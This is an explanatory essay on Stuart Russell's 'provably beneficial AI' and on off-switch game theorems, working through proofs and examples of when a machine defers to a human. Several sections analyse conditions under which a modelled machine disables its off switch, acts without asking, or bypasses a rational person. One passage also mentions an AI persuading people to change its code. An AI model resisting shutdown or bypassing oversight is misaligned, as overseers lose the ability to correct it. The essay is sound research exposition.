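# What formal proof can and cannot guarantee about beneficial AI behavior

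## What "provably beneficial" was meant to say

Provably beneficial AI is the research goal of building AI systems together with a mathematical proof that people will be better off for having them. The phrase comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which aims to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems".

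Russell and his colleagues have proved theorems about small games between one person and one machine. Russell has also sketched a far stronger theorem, which nobody has proved. He has used "provably beneficial" for both, so a reader can easily think the stronger theorem has been proved.

### Fixed objectives, and a machine that is unsure

AI researchers usually write down an objective and have a machine search for actions that achieve it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that this approach fails outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. A faulty objective does little damage in a weak machine, but a capable machine pursues it efficiently and has a reason to prevent interference. For example, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches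 the robot off.

Russell's alternative, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and has to treat people's behavior as evidence about them. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. It also gives the machine a reason to let a person switch it off, under the assumptions of the off-switch game, a model by Russell and his colleagues.

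An example from the book helps with the vocabulary. Harriet books flights through a software assistant that has no record of where she likes to sit. Her *utility* for a seat is a number that measures how good the seat is for her. The assistant does not know that number, so it works with probabilities. Russell gives none, but suppose it starts with even odds that she cares a lot about having an aisle seat. Those odds are its *prior*, its probabilities before it sees any evidence. Harriet then accepts the window seat that the airline offers and never opens the seat map. Suppose that a traveler who cared would do this one time in five, and a traveler who did not care four times in five. The probability that Harriet cares then falls to

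(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

This is the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence. To choose a seat, the assistant averages Harriet's possible utilities for each option, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average, or *expected utility*.

In an *assistance game* Harriet knows that the assistant is learning from her. She and the assistant both act, Harriet's utility is the score for both, and only Harriet knows what it is. She may now do things partly to teach. She might insist on an aisle seat on a short flight, where she hardly minds, so that the assistant gets the long flight right. (Russell's group first published the idea under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which is still common in the literature.)

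### What a theorem commits its author to

Every theorem has the form "if these premises hold, this follows". A proof only draws out what the premises already contain, so, as Russell puts it, a theorem is only as good as the assumptions that go into it.

One of the small games in his book illustrates this. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth v dollars to Harriet and a staple 1 − v. The machine does not know v and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the solution, it treats Harriet's choice as a signal of what to make. If she makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, and the total of 51 pairs is worth $51 whatever v is. If she makes two staples, the machine makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 92(1 − v) dollars. That beats $51 only when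 v is below about 44.6 cents. By symmetry, making two paperclips is better only when v is above about 55.4 cents, and between the two thresholds Harriet should make one of each. The machine can therefore choose well for her without learning v exactly.

Russell calls this machine "provably beneficial to Harriet under the assumptions stated", and he also assumes that Harriet plays the game correctly. A slide from his 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, shows how much she can lose if she doesn't. If a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51 cents, a Harriet who thinks only of her own two items will make two staples, worth $1.02, instead of one of each, worth $1.00. The machine infers that she strongly prefers staples, and she ends up with $46.92 instead of $51.00, which is still much more than she would have alone. The proof is valid, but it no longer guarantees the best outcome because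 one of its assumptions is false.

The premises of pure mathematics are true by definition, but a theorem about the real world needs premises that are true there. Otherwise, Russell writes, "you've proved something about an imaginary world". He thinks imaginary worlds can still be useful. Structural engineers, for example, assume that beams are perfectly rigid, although no real beam is. If the forces they calculate would bend a real steel beam only slightly, they can trust the result. If the beam is under heavy compression, a slight bend can produce sideways forces that bend it further until it fails, so the engineers have to redo the calculation with a flexible beam. They know from long experience when to switch, but Russell concedes that AI researchers have very little such experience with the premises they will need.

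A proof checked by computer still depends on the theorem's statement and premises. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean, but a cryptography blogger writes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that such proofs remain highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that human experts often have to check the formulation.

### Four things a proof can be about

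When someone claims to have proved an AI "beneficial", the proof may be about a game, an algorithm, a program or a deployed system.

The paperclip theorem is about a game. It covers two idealized players and a table of payoffs, with no code and no hardware.

A theorem about an algorithm applies to a procedure on every input that meets the theorem's premises. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of procedures that infer what someone wants from what they do. Russell reports formal guarantees that these procedures can extract enough information for a machine to do as well as the person it observes. These guarantees concern how well the machine imitates, so their value depends on how good the observed behavior is.

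In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell discussed, for example, DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, as written, could never change its goal of raising the score.

DQN could act only within the game. A machine with an arm in the same room as the console could tamper with whatever produces the score on the screen. Ruling that out takes a harder proof, because the theorem has to cover both the computation and the physical world. A proof about a deployed system is of this kind, since it must cover the actual software and hardware and the people and surroundings they affect. Russell's model for such a proof was air traffic control. Engineers write a very conservative description of how airplanes can accelerate and prove that no two collide under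 any motion it allows. The theorem holds in reality as long as real airplanes move only in ways the description allows.

Each step towards the deployed system needs its own premise. A result about a game carries over to an algorithm only if the algorithm solves the game. Russell states this condition explicitly in *How to make AI that works, for us*, a BBC Science Focus article for lay readers, where researchers define a formal problem and machines are guaranteed to be beneficial "if they solve it". A result about an algorithm carries over to a program only if the code implements the algorithm, and a result about a program carries over to a deployed system only if the hardware and the people behave as the theorem describes.

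An early objection, raised on the forum LessWrong in the thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, was that no proof of alignment with human values can ever exist, because "human being", like "baldness", has no mathematical definition. The objection fails against theorems about games, where "the human" is a player defined by the author. It has more force against a theorem about a deployed system. The airplane example suggests a partial answer, because a conservative description only has to contain the real thing, not match it exactly. However, nobody has a conservative description of human beings comparable to the one for airplanes.

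### The theorem Russell would like to prove

On the first page of the chapter "Provably Beneficial AI" in *Human Compatible*, Russell calls "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise". He sketches the kind of theorem he hopes for. Its premises describe a machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, the learning algorithm inside each component and the internal feedback it optimizes, along with "a few more conditions" that he does not specify. Its conclusion is that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior will be almost as valuable to people as the best that any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could achieve.

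Russell does not put this in symbols, but it has a familiar shape. Write V for the value to people of what the machine does, and V* for the highest value that any machine of the same capacity could reach. The theorem would then read

Pr[ V ≥ V* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are both very small. It would have to hold however intelligent the components became. Since any such machine could also sit idle, V* is at least the value of an idle machine, so the theorem would also guarantee that people almost never end up more than ε worse off than with a machine that does nothing. All of this depends on V. Someone has to define what counts as value for people before there is anything to prove.

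Russell explains why his wording is cautious. He asks for the best *possible* behavior because perfect behavior is almost certainly beyond any computer, as perfect play already is in the board game Go. He asks for high probability because chance can mislead any machine that learns. For example, after forty zeros in a row at roulette, a sensible learner concludes that someone has rigged the table, and it may be wrong. He also writes that researchers are "a long way" from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

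His sharpest warning comes from cryptography, where engineers can prove that a protocol for sending passwords is secure and attackers still steal the passwords. The proof is valid, but its premises treat the protocol as a purely digital process, and the computer that runs it is a physical object. An attacker can record the sound of the keyboard or measure voltages on the power line while the machine encrypts. Tampere University's *Side-channel and fault attacks (advanced)*, a course text from autumn 2026, describes these side-channel attacks as a growing concern because more and more connected devices sit where an attacker can get at them.

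Russell sees the same gap in AI. Suppose designers prove that a learning program cannot overwrite its own code. The program might still learn to persuade people to change the code for it. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't provide the protection everyone expected.

He therefore wants researchers to be suspicious when a proof of safety succeeds, and to check whether it relies on unrealistically strong premises or too weak a definition of safety. When a proof fails, they should improve the design rather than add a convenient premise. He accepts a few premises because without them "we might as well go home", for example that the universe follows laws a machine can learn, and that people have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences. But he calls the way preferences change a serious philosophical challenge to the whole idea. His own chapter mostly assumes a rational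 human. He compares this to assuming that a beam is rigid, but suspects it is much worse.

### The same words on a slide

In 2015, answering a question from the website Edge, Russell wrote that the field should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". When Quanta Magazine asked him that year what this meant, he called it "a deliberately provocative statement" because proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped to show that a machine that had the basics of those values right could not be very harmful. An early slide deck, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, proposed "Provably* beneficial* AI", with asterisks on the first two words, followed by "Yes, but how?" By January 2017, his slides in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) included a "desired theorem" that the human is provably better off with the robot.

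The word "desired" no longer appears in the 2019 talk. Under a diagram of the off-switch game, Russell wrote that the robot has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off, and on the next line, "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial". His September 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the theorem line without the diagram or any list of premises. The next slide lists what the basic theory still has to cover, including groups of people and people who are not rational. Both the incentive line and the theorem line appear again in his spring 2021 lecture to Berkeley students, *The Future of AI*.

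Russell has explained the line on the slide more exactly elsewhere. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* says that in some simple cases, and under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions", the person's expected reward is higher with the robot available than without it, whatever the person's actual reward function is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the even weaker claim that the robot has "non-negative value", which allows for zero, and only under certain assumptions about its prior. Both versions compare having the machine with not having it. The theorem he sketched in *Human Compatible* sets a much stricter standard, because it compares the machine with the best that any machine of its capacity could do, and it is meant to hold for machines in the real world.

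Russell has stayed cautious about deployed systems. He argued in a 2020 keynote that current AI frameworks could not yet deliver AI that is simply good, as the United Nations' telecommunications agency reported in *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?* According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he told an Oxford audience five years later that the game results point to guarantees that "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI. Fortune (February 2026) reported that he thought companies and governments were far off the mark.

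The line on the slides is about a "robot", which could mean either a player in a game or a machine in somebody's kitchen. Which has anyone proved beneficial: the game's idealized player, an algorithm, a program, or a deployed system?

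## The off-switch theorem and its proof

Like the paperclip theorem, the off-switch theorem is about an idealized player in a game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley studied when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The paper, published in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, begins with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some people had argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if it was programmed to preserve itself. Others replied that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay on. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if it is off. The paper models the dispute as a small game and works out the machine's best move.

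*The Off Switch*, an early set of slides by the lead author, Hadfield-Menell, explains why the problem is hard. A designer who gives a machine a fixed reward function also decides, knowingly or not, whether the machine prefers to be on or off. If it prefers to be on, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it prefers to be off, it has a reason to switch itself off and do no work. For almost any reward function, the machine in this problem is therefore "either useless or dangerous". The designer wants a machine that keeps working unless someone presses the switch, which she needs because she can't say in advance whether she will want to press it.

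### The game

The machine is considering one action, whose utility to Harriet is U. Harriet knows U, but the machine has only a prior over its possible values. It may lack information about her tastes, or about some fact of the world that she knows.

The machine moves first. It can act at once, for example by disabling the switch and going ahead; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, telling Harriet what it proposes and waiting for her to allow the action or press the switch. As in any assistance game, both players' payoff is Harriet's utility.

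| Machine's move | Harriet presses the switch | Harriet lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Assigning zero to the machine being off only sets the starting point of the scale. A positive U means the action is better for Harriet than having the machine off, and a negative U means it is worse.

Harriet's behavior enters through a function π. For each value of U, π(U) is the chance that she lets the action go ahead. The expected utility of deferring is then E[π(U)U], where E stands for the expected value under the machine's prior. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the machine's best alternative to deferring is worth whichever of these is larger. The incentive to defer is the difference:

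Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If Δ is positive, the machine prefers deferring over acting on its own or switching itself off, so it defers and avoids both failures in the slides. If Δ is negative, it acts or switches itself off, whichever is better, without asking.

### Theorem 1: a rational person

Suppose that Harriet is rational in the narrow sense that she allows every action worth at least 0 to her and stops every action worth less. Then π(U) is 1 when U is 0 or more and 0 otherwise. By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the machine gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

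If the machine defers, Harriet gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the larger of U and 0. Acting gives her U and switching off gives her 0, so deferring is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U. It is therefore at least as good on average, whatever probabilities the machine uses, so Δ cannot be negative.

For the second part, compare deferring with each alternative separately. Deferring beats acting only when U is negative, because that is when Harriet steps in. Its average advantage over acting is

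E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0),

the average harm of a bad action times the chance that the action is bad. Deferring beats switching off only when U is positive, and its average advantage there is

E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0).

Δ is the smaller of these two numbers. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both numbers are positive, so Δ is too. If it assigns zero probability to either possibility, one of the numbers is 0, and so is Δ.

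The proof does not depend on the shape of the machine's prior. Even if the machine is badly wrong about how likely Harriet is to want something, a rational Harriet will still get the larger of U and 0 if the machine defers to her. But the proof requires Harriet to decide correctly every time. The paper compares the result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. The machine learns from Harriet's decision whether U is positive or negative, and waiting for her decision does not reduce the payoff.

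### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem in *Human Compatible* with the example of booking an expensive hotel. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a philosophical critique of the theorem, retells the example and adds a variant. Harriet's assistant is deciding whether to book the hotel for her. It estimates that her utility from the booking is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely.

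The average of that range is 10, so an assistant that could only book or do nothing would book. Now let it ask. There is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the idea, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she doesn't, in which case she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula from the proof gives the same number. The bad bookings would have cost Harriet 20 on average, they make up 40% of the cases, and 0.4 × 20 is 8.

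In Neth's variant, the range runs from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Harriet wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. The assistant still has a reason to ask, because the model assumes that asking doesn't itself reduce utility. If the time Harriet spent answering reduced utility by more than 0.5, the assistant would do better to book without asking.

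The theorem also applies to actions that look bad. If the range ran from −60 to 40, an assistant deciding without asking Harriet would do nothing, because booking would be worth −10 on average. Asking would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, since there is a 40% chance that Harriet likes the hotel, and booking would be worth 20 on average if she does.

### A person at the switch, and lightning

A switch protects Harriet only if someone presses it for the right reasons. Suppose instead that lightning operates the switch, with a 40% chance of turning the assistant off if it waits, whether or not the hotel is a good idea. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking at once, so Δ is −4 and the assistant should disable the switch.

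The booking goes ahead 60% of the time whether Harriet or lightning controls the switch, but Harriet blocks only bad bookings, while lightning blocks good and bad ones alike. With lightning, if p is the fixed chance that the machine stays on, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This value lies between 0 and E[U], so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At best the machine is indifferent, which is also the most that an earlier proposal for altering a machine's utility function could achieve.

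The same point explains why most AI research had ignored uncertainty about utility. A machine that can learn nothing more about U behaves the same whether its prior runs from −40 to 60 or is the single number 10. Only the average matters, so researchers could use it alone. This shortcut fails when a person controls an off switch, because her decision is evidence about U. A machine that doesn't treat her decision as evidence is in the same position as the machine facing lightning. To defer, a machine must therefore be unsure about U and also expect Harriet's decision to depend on what the action is worth to her.

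### A machine that is already certain

Suppose the machine is sure that the action is worth exactly u. There is nothing left to average, and the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = π(u)u − max{u, 0}.

If u is positive, Δ equals −u(1 − π(u)). The machine already knows that the action is good, so asking Harriet changes the outcome only if she mistakenly refuses. If u is negative, Δ equals uπ(u). The machine already knows that the action is bad, so asking changes the outcome only if she mistakenly approves. Neither expression can be more than 0, and each equals 0 only if Harriet is certain to decide correctly.

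The paper's corollary to Theorem 1 is that a machine that is certain of the utility defers only to a rational person. Even then Δ is exactly 0, so the machine has no positive reason to keep its switch working. If it has any doubt about Harriet's rationality, Δ is negative and it doesn't defer. For example, an assistant that is sure the hotel is worth 10, and thinks there is a 5% chance that Harriet refuses it by mistake, has a Δ of −0.5 and books without asking.

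(Readers who check the original should know that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print the two cases with their conditions swapped. Read literally, the printed version would make Δ zero or positive for every machine that is certain, which contradicts the corollary. The lead author's dissertation, Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, has them the right way round.)

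### Theorem 2: a person who makes mistakes

Nobody decides correctly every time, and for some people the switch would be a bad idea. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car's task is clearly to drive there safely. If something were wrong with the driving, the toddler could hardly understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly, so it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. This argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and, as the paper notes, clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

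Most people are somewhere between the toddler and the rational Harriet. The paper represents them with a noisily rational person, who may well get unimportant decisions wrong but seldom gets important ones wrong:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decisions approach coin tosses. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time and an action worth 0.1 about 52% of the time. (The dissertation defines β the other way round, so that a large β means few mistakes.)

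Theorem 2 holds for this person and for others with a smooth π, but it needs a premise about the machine that Theorem 1 did not. The machine's beliefs about U must follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Harriet *corrects* the machine when she overrules its best guess. If μ is positive, the machine left to itself would act, so a correction means that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, it would switch itself off, so a correction means that she tells it to go ahead. The theorem is

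Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction),

where π′(U) is the slope of π, the rate at which Harriet's chance of approval rises as the action gets better for her.

The proof uses a standard fact about the normal distribution. For any smooth function f,

E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

With π in place of f, the value of deferring is μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, the machine's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the chance that Harriet presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract. The part that counts against deferring is then |μ|E[π(U)], and E[π(U)] is the chance that she lets the action go ahead. Both cases fit the theorem. (The printed proof pairs the signs of μ with the wrong cases here as well, but the theorem itself is correct.)

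|μ| Pr(correction) is the loss the machine would expect if corrections came at random. In the hotel example with lightning, μ was 10 and the chance of a strike was 40%, which gives the loss of 4 found above.

The term σ²E[π′(U)] is what the machine gains because Harriet's corrections are not random. It is 0 if she ignores U, because she is then equally likely to approve every action and the slope of π is 0. It grows with σ, because a machine that is less sure of U makes more mistakes that she can catch. If the slope is negative on average, meaning that she tends to stop good actions more readily than bad ones, Δ is negative and the machine never defers.

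For the noisily rational person, the average slope equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to choose either option and close to 0 when the machine can predict her decision. Someone who presses the switch almost every time therefore gives the machine little reason to ask, even if she has no bias towards bad actions.

### The same machine with two different people

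Take a machine whose beliefs about U have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting without asking is worth 1.

Suppose first that Harriet is rational. Her chance of approval jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the average slope is simply the height of the bell curve at that point, about 0.242. She corrects the machine whenever U is negative, which has a probability of about 0.159. This gives

Δ ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = +0.083,

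and the machine asks.

Now suppose that Harriet misjudges every action by a random amount, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that she approves whatever looks better than nothing. Her chance of approval is then π(U) = Φ(U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve has almost the same shape as the paper's formula for a noisily rational person and makes the arithmetic simpler. She allows an action worth 1 about 84% of the time and an action worth −1 about 16% of the time. The average slope is now about 0.220, the chance of a correction is about 0.240, and

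Δ ≈ 0.220 − 0.240 = −0.020.

The machine acts without asking. Its goal and its beliefs about the action are the same as before, and only Harriet has changed. She still stops bad actions fairly well, which gains about 0.066 on average, compared with 0.083 for the rational Harriet. But she also stops some good ones, which loses about 0.086.

The balance depends on how good the machine expects the action to be. With the standard deviation still at 1, the incentive to defer is:

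| Mean of U | Δ with a rational Harriet | Δ with the erring Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.399 | +0.282 |
| 1 | +0.083 | −0.020 |
| 2 | +0.008 | −0.054 |
| 3 | +0.0004 | −0.021 |

At a mean of 0, the machine expects acting and switching off to be equally good, so it asks both the rational Harriet and the one who makes mistakes. As the mean rises, the incentive to ask a rational Harriet stays positive, as Theorem 1 requires, but becomes tiny. At a mean of 3, even very rare mistakes would outweigh it. The theorem's guarantee is thus weakest when the machine is most confident, and Harriet most needs to stop a machine that is confident and wrong about what she wants.

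More uncertainty can restore the incentive to defer. With a mean of 1 and the erring Harriet, Δ turns positive once the standard deviation passes about 1.07 and reaches about +0.32 at a standard deviation of 2. Hadfield-Menell's slides conclude that, in general, the more a person errs, the more uncertain the machine has to be before it will defer.

The slides also include the case of someone who is perfectly consistent but mistaken about her own preferences. Suppose Harriet allows only actions worth more than 1, when she should allow any worth more than 0. The machine's beliefs still have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The average slope is now about 0.399, higher than for the rational Harriet, but she overrules the machine half the time and Δ is about −0.101. So the average slope is a poor measure of rationality by itself. The paper's claim is only that it can be seen "loosely" as one.

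### What extra uncertainty costs

If uncertainty makes machines defer, a designer might be tempted to exaggerate it. The paper considers a designer who programs a machine for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers vary, and the customer will give the machine a rough indication of what the action is worth to them. The designer can keep the machine more uncertain than it should be by programming it to treat this indication as less reliable than it is.

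Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the incentive, Δ, rises with the machine's uncertainty. The customer's average utility, however, is highest when the machine is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and it falls if the designer adds more uncertainty. They plotted these results for worked cases and gave no general theorem about the trade-off.

The example of the erring Harriet shows how the loss arises. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 but the designer sets it to 2. The machine then calculates a Δ of +0.32 and defers. Harriet gets 0.98 on average, when she would have got 1 if the machine had acted. The designer may think a loss of 0.02 is worth accepting to protect against errors in the machine's model of Harriet. But the game contains no such errors, so it can't be used to calculate what that protection is worth.

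The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. If an assistant that can propose any of ten hotels dismisses Harriet's hints as noise, it will propose whatever most customers like. Harriet can refuse, but the game then ends and she gets 0, although another hotel on the list might have suited her well. In the paper's calculations, the same increase in Δ loses the customer more utility as the number of actions grows. The paper concludes that designers should represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. It also says that human oversight is likely to become harder to secure as the machine's decisions become more complex.

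### An incentive inside a one-shot game

Both theorems establish when a machine has an incentive to defer, assuming it already aims to maximize Harriet's utility, moves once, and predicts her decisions as the model describes. The machine can learn about U only from Harriet's use of the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. With another source of information, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In the hotel example, an assistant that could learn Harriet's exact utility from her old emails would get 18 this way, the same as by asking her. If she sometimes made mistakes, it would do better with the emails.

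The paper leaves repeated decisions and misspecification to future work. It also omits a second person, a penalty for disabling the switch, and the possibility that Harriet is unsure what the machine is planning. It describes its model of human error as very simple. The paper compares the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game that researchers use to represent many real conflicts. The claim that its main lessons should carry over to more complicated settings is a judgment that the paper does not prove.

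Hadfield-Menell was just as careful in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on catastrophic risk from AI. Hadfield-Menell said that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. They can show which designs are likely to fail and what to aim for, but they give no direct recipe for building it. Hadfield-Menell argued that designing a system as the solution to an assistance game with the technology of that time would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce the risk to humanity's survival, because existing methods of inference could not keep track of the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need.

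The off-switch game assumes that its machine has a purpose, which is to maximize Harriet's utility. Russell questions this kind of assumption in *Human Compatible*. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, does not always act as if its purpose were to win, though it is natural to describe it that way. When it calculates that a perfect opponent would beat it, it plays more or less at random and doesn't try to set traps, even though a real opponent might fall for one. Russell concludes that arguments that start by supposing a robot has a certain purpose can help intuition but "cannot lead to theorems about real machines". Such theorems would need a much more precise definition of what it means for a machine to have a purpose.

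## What the theorem assumes about the human

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's purpose is to serve Harriet. It also assumes that she decides correctly, that she knows everything the machine knows about whether the action is good for her, that asking her has no downside, and that the machine can treat her decision as evidence of what she wants. Since 2017, several research groups have dropped or weakened these assumptions and worked out whether the machine still defers to her.

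### A person who makes mistakes of any kind

Theorem 2 allowed for human error, but it required the machine's beliefs to follow a bell curve, and the original paper's worked examples used one particular formula for that error. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered both restrictions unrealistic and found a way to avoid them.

The model represents irrationality as a random utility function. With some probability Harriet maximizes her true utility, and otherwise she maximizes its exact negative. This works because she has only two options once the machine defers, so a mistake always means choosing the worse one, as a rational person with the opposite wishes would. The mathematics for rational players therefore also applies to a person who makes mistakes.

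Five numbers settle the machine's best move. Write q for the probability that the action is good, G for its average benefit if it is good, and B for its average harm if it is bad. Harriet allows a good action with probability r and stops a bad one with probability s. Deferring is then worth

q·r·G − (1 − q)(1 − s)·B.

Acting at once is worth qG − (1 − q)B. Deferring beats acting when

(1 − q)·s·B > q(1 − r)·G,

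that is, when the harm Harriet would prevent by stopping bad actions is greater than the benefit she would lose by stopping good ones.

In the hotel example, q is 0.6, G is 30 and B is 20. If Harriet is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case, deferring is worth 14.4 − 1.6 = 12.8 and booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant asks. It stops asking if her accuracy falls below about 69%. In Neth's variant, where the assistant is already 90% sure, it asks only if her accuracy is at least about 98.8%.

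The kind of mistake matters too. If Harriet accepts every good hotel and half of the bad ones, deferring to her is worth 14, so the assistant still asks her. If she refuses every bad hotel and half of the good ones, deferring is worth 9, and the assistant books without asking.

The machine therefore defers only under a certain condition, which the model specifies exactly for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. But the model takes r and s as given, and a real machine would need some way to obtain them.

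Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who minimizes her own utility is a counterintuitive model of irrationality. This makes no difference to the numbers when there are only two options, but it would with a longer list, since someone who misses the best hotel seldom picks the worst. They also object that the machine in that model never learns Harriet's preferences, although learning them is the purpose of an assistance game.

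Their own model is a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player acts on it. Harriet first compares several pairs of recipes, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and tells the machine which she prefers in each pair. The machine uses her answers to estimate her utility for every recipe, with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate. It can then cook a new recipe, stay with the best one she knows, or let her choose. Harriet is *boundedly rational*, meaning rational within the limits of her abilities. She misjudges each recipe by a random amount, as the erring Harriet did in the off-switch game.

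The results agree with those of the original game: once the person is boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient.

Benavoli and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a second version, in which Harriet makes no random errors but cannot tell two recipes apart if their utilities differ by less than a fixed amount. The proposition they prove for this version is weaker than that conclusion. A machine that is certain does worse by deferring only when the utilities are that close. When they are further apart, Harriet always chooses correctly, so deferring loses nothing and even a machine that is certain has no reason to disable the switch.

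Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 error-prone comparisons. A machine that kept only a single best estimate of Harriet's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three other machines tracked their uncertainty in different ways but made similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build AI systems on methods that ignore uncertainty. The test was an easy one, because the machine in their game is given the exact distribution of Harriet's errors.

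### What each side knows

In the original game Harriet knows U, and the machine knows nothing that she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that the two might have different information about the world. They worried about a machine that lacks some key fact and chooses a course Harriet knows to be disastrous. But a capable machine with more sensors and faster processing will often know things that Harriet doesn't.

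Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, study both directions in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their game, Harriet and the machine each observe part of the situation before the machine moves. Harriet is perfectly rational given what she knows, the machine loses nothing by asking, and both players want the same outcome. Garber and colleagues look for the best pair of rules for what the machine and Harriet should each do after each observation.

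Their main example is about deleting files. Harriet's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her assistant obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it is. Running the code has these payoffs:

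| Harriet's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete anything. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks. Harriet doesn't know what kind of code she is approving. On version 1.0 the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is +2, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth 1.

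Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Harriet still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases now yield +3, −1, 0 and +5. The average is 7/4, higher than for any other pair of rules.

All of the gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. When the assistant always asked, Harriet refused this code even though it would have worked, because for all she knew it would crash her computer. But the assistant now also runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known what it was. The best assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. Theorem 1 is still true, but its premise that Harriet knows the value of the action does not hold here.

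If the assistant could tell her what kind of code it had, she would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Always asking would then be optimal again. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine can pass on everything it observes, at least one best pair of rules has it always defer.

The better-informed party can safely make the decision. Suppose Harriet knows everything relevant that the machine knows. She can then achieve alone whatever the two of them could achieve by dividing the decisions, because she can work out what the machine would have done and do the same. The machine therefore loses nothing by always deferring to her. This result is more general than Theorem 1 because neither of them needs to know the whole situation. Likewise, if the machine knows everything relevant that Harriet knows, including her tastes, it loses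 nothing by never asking her.

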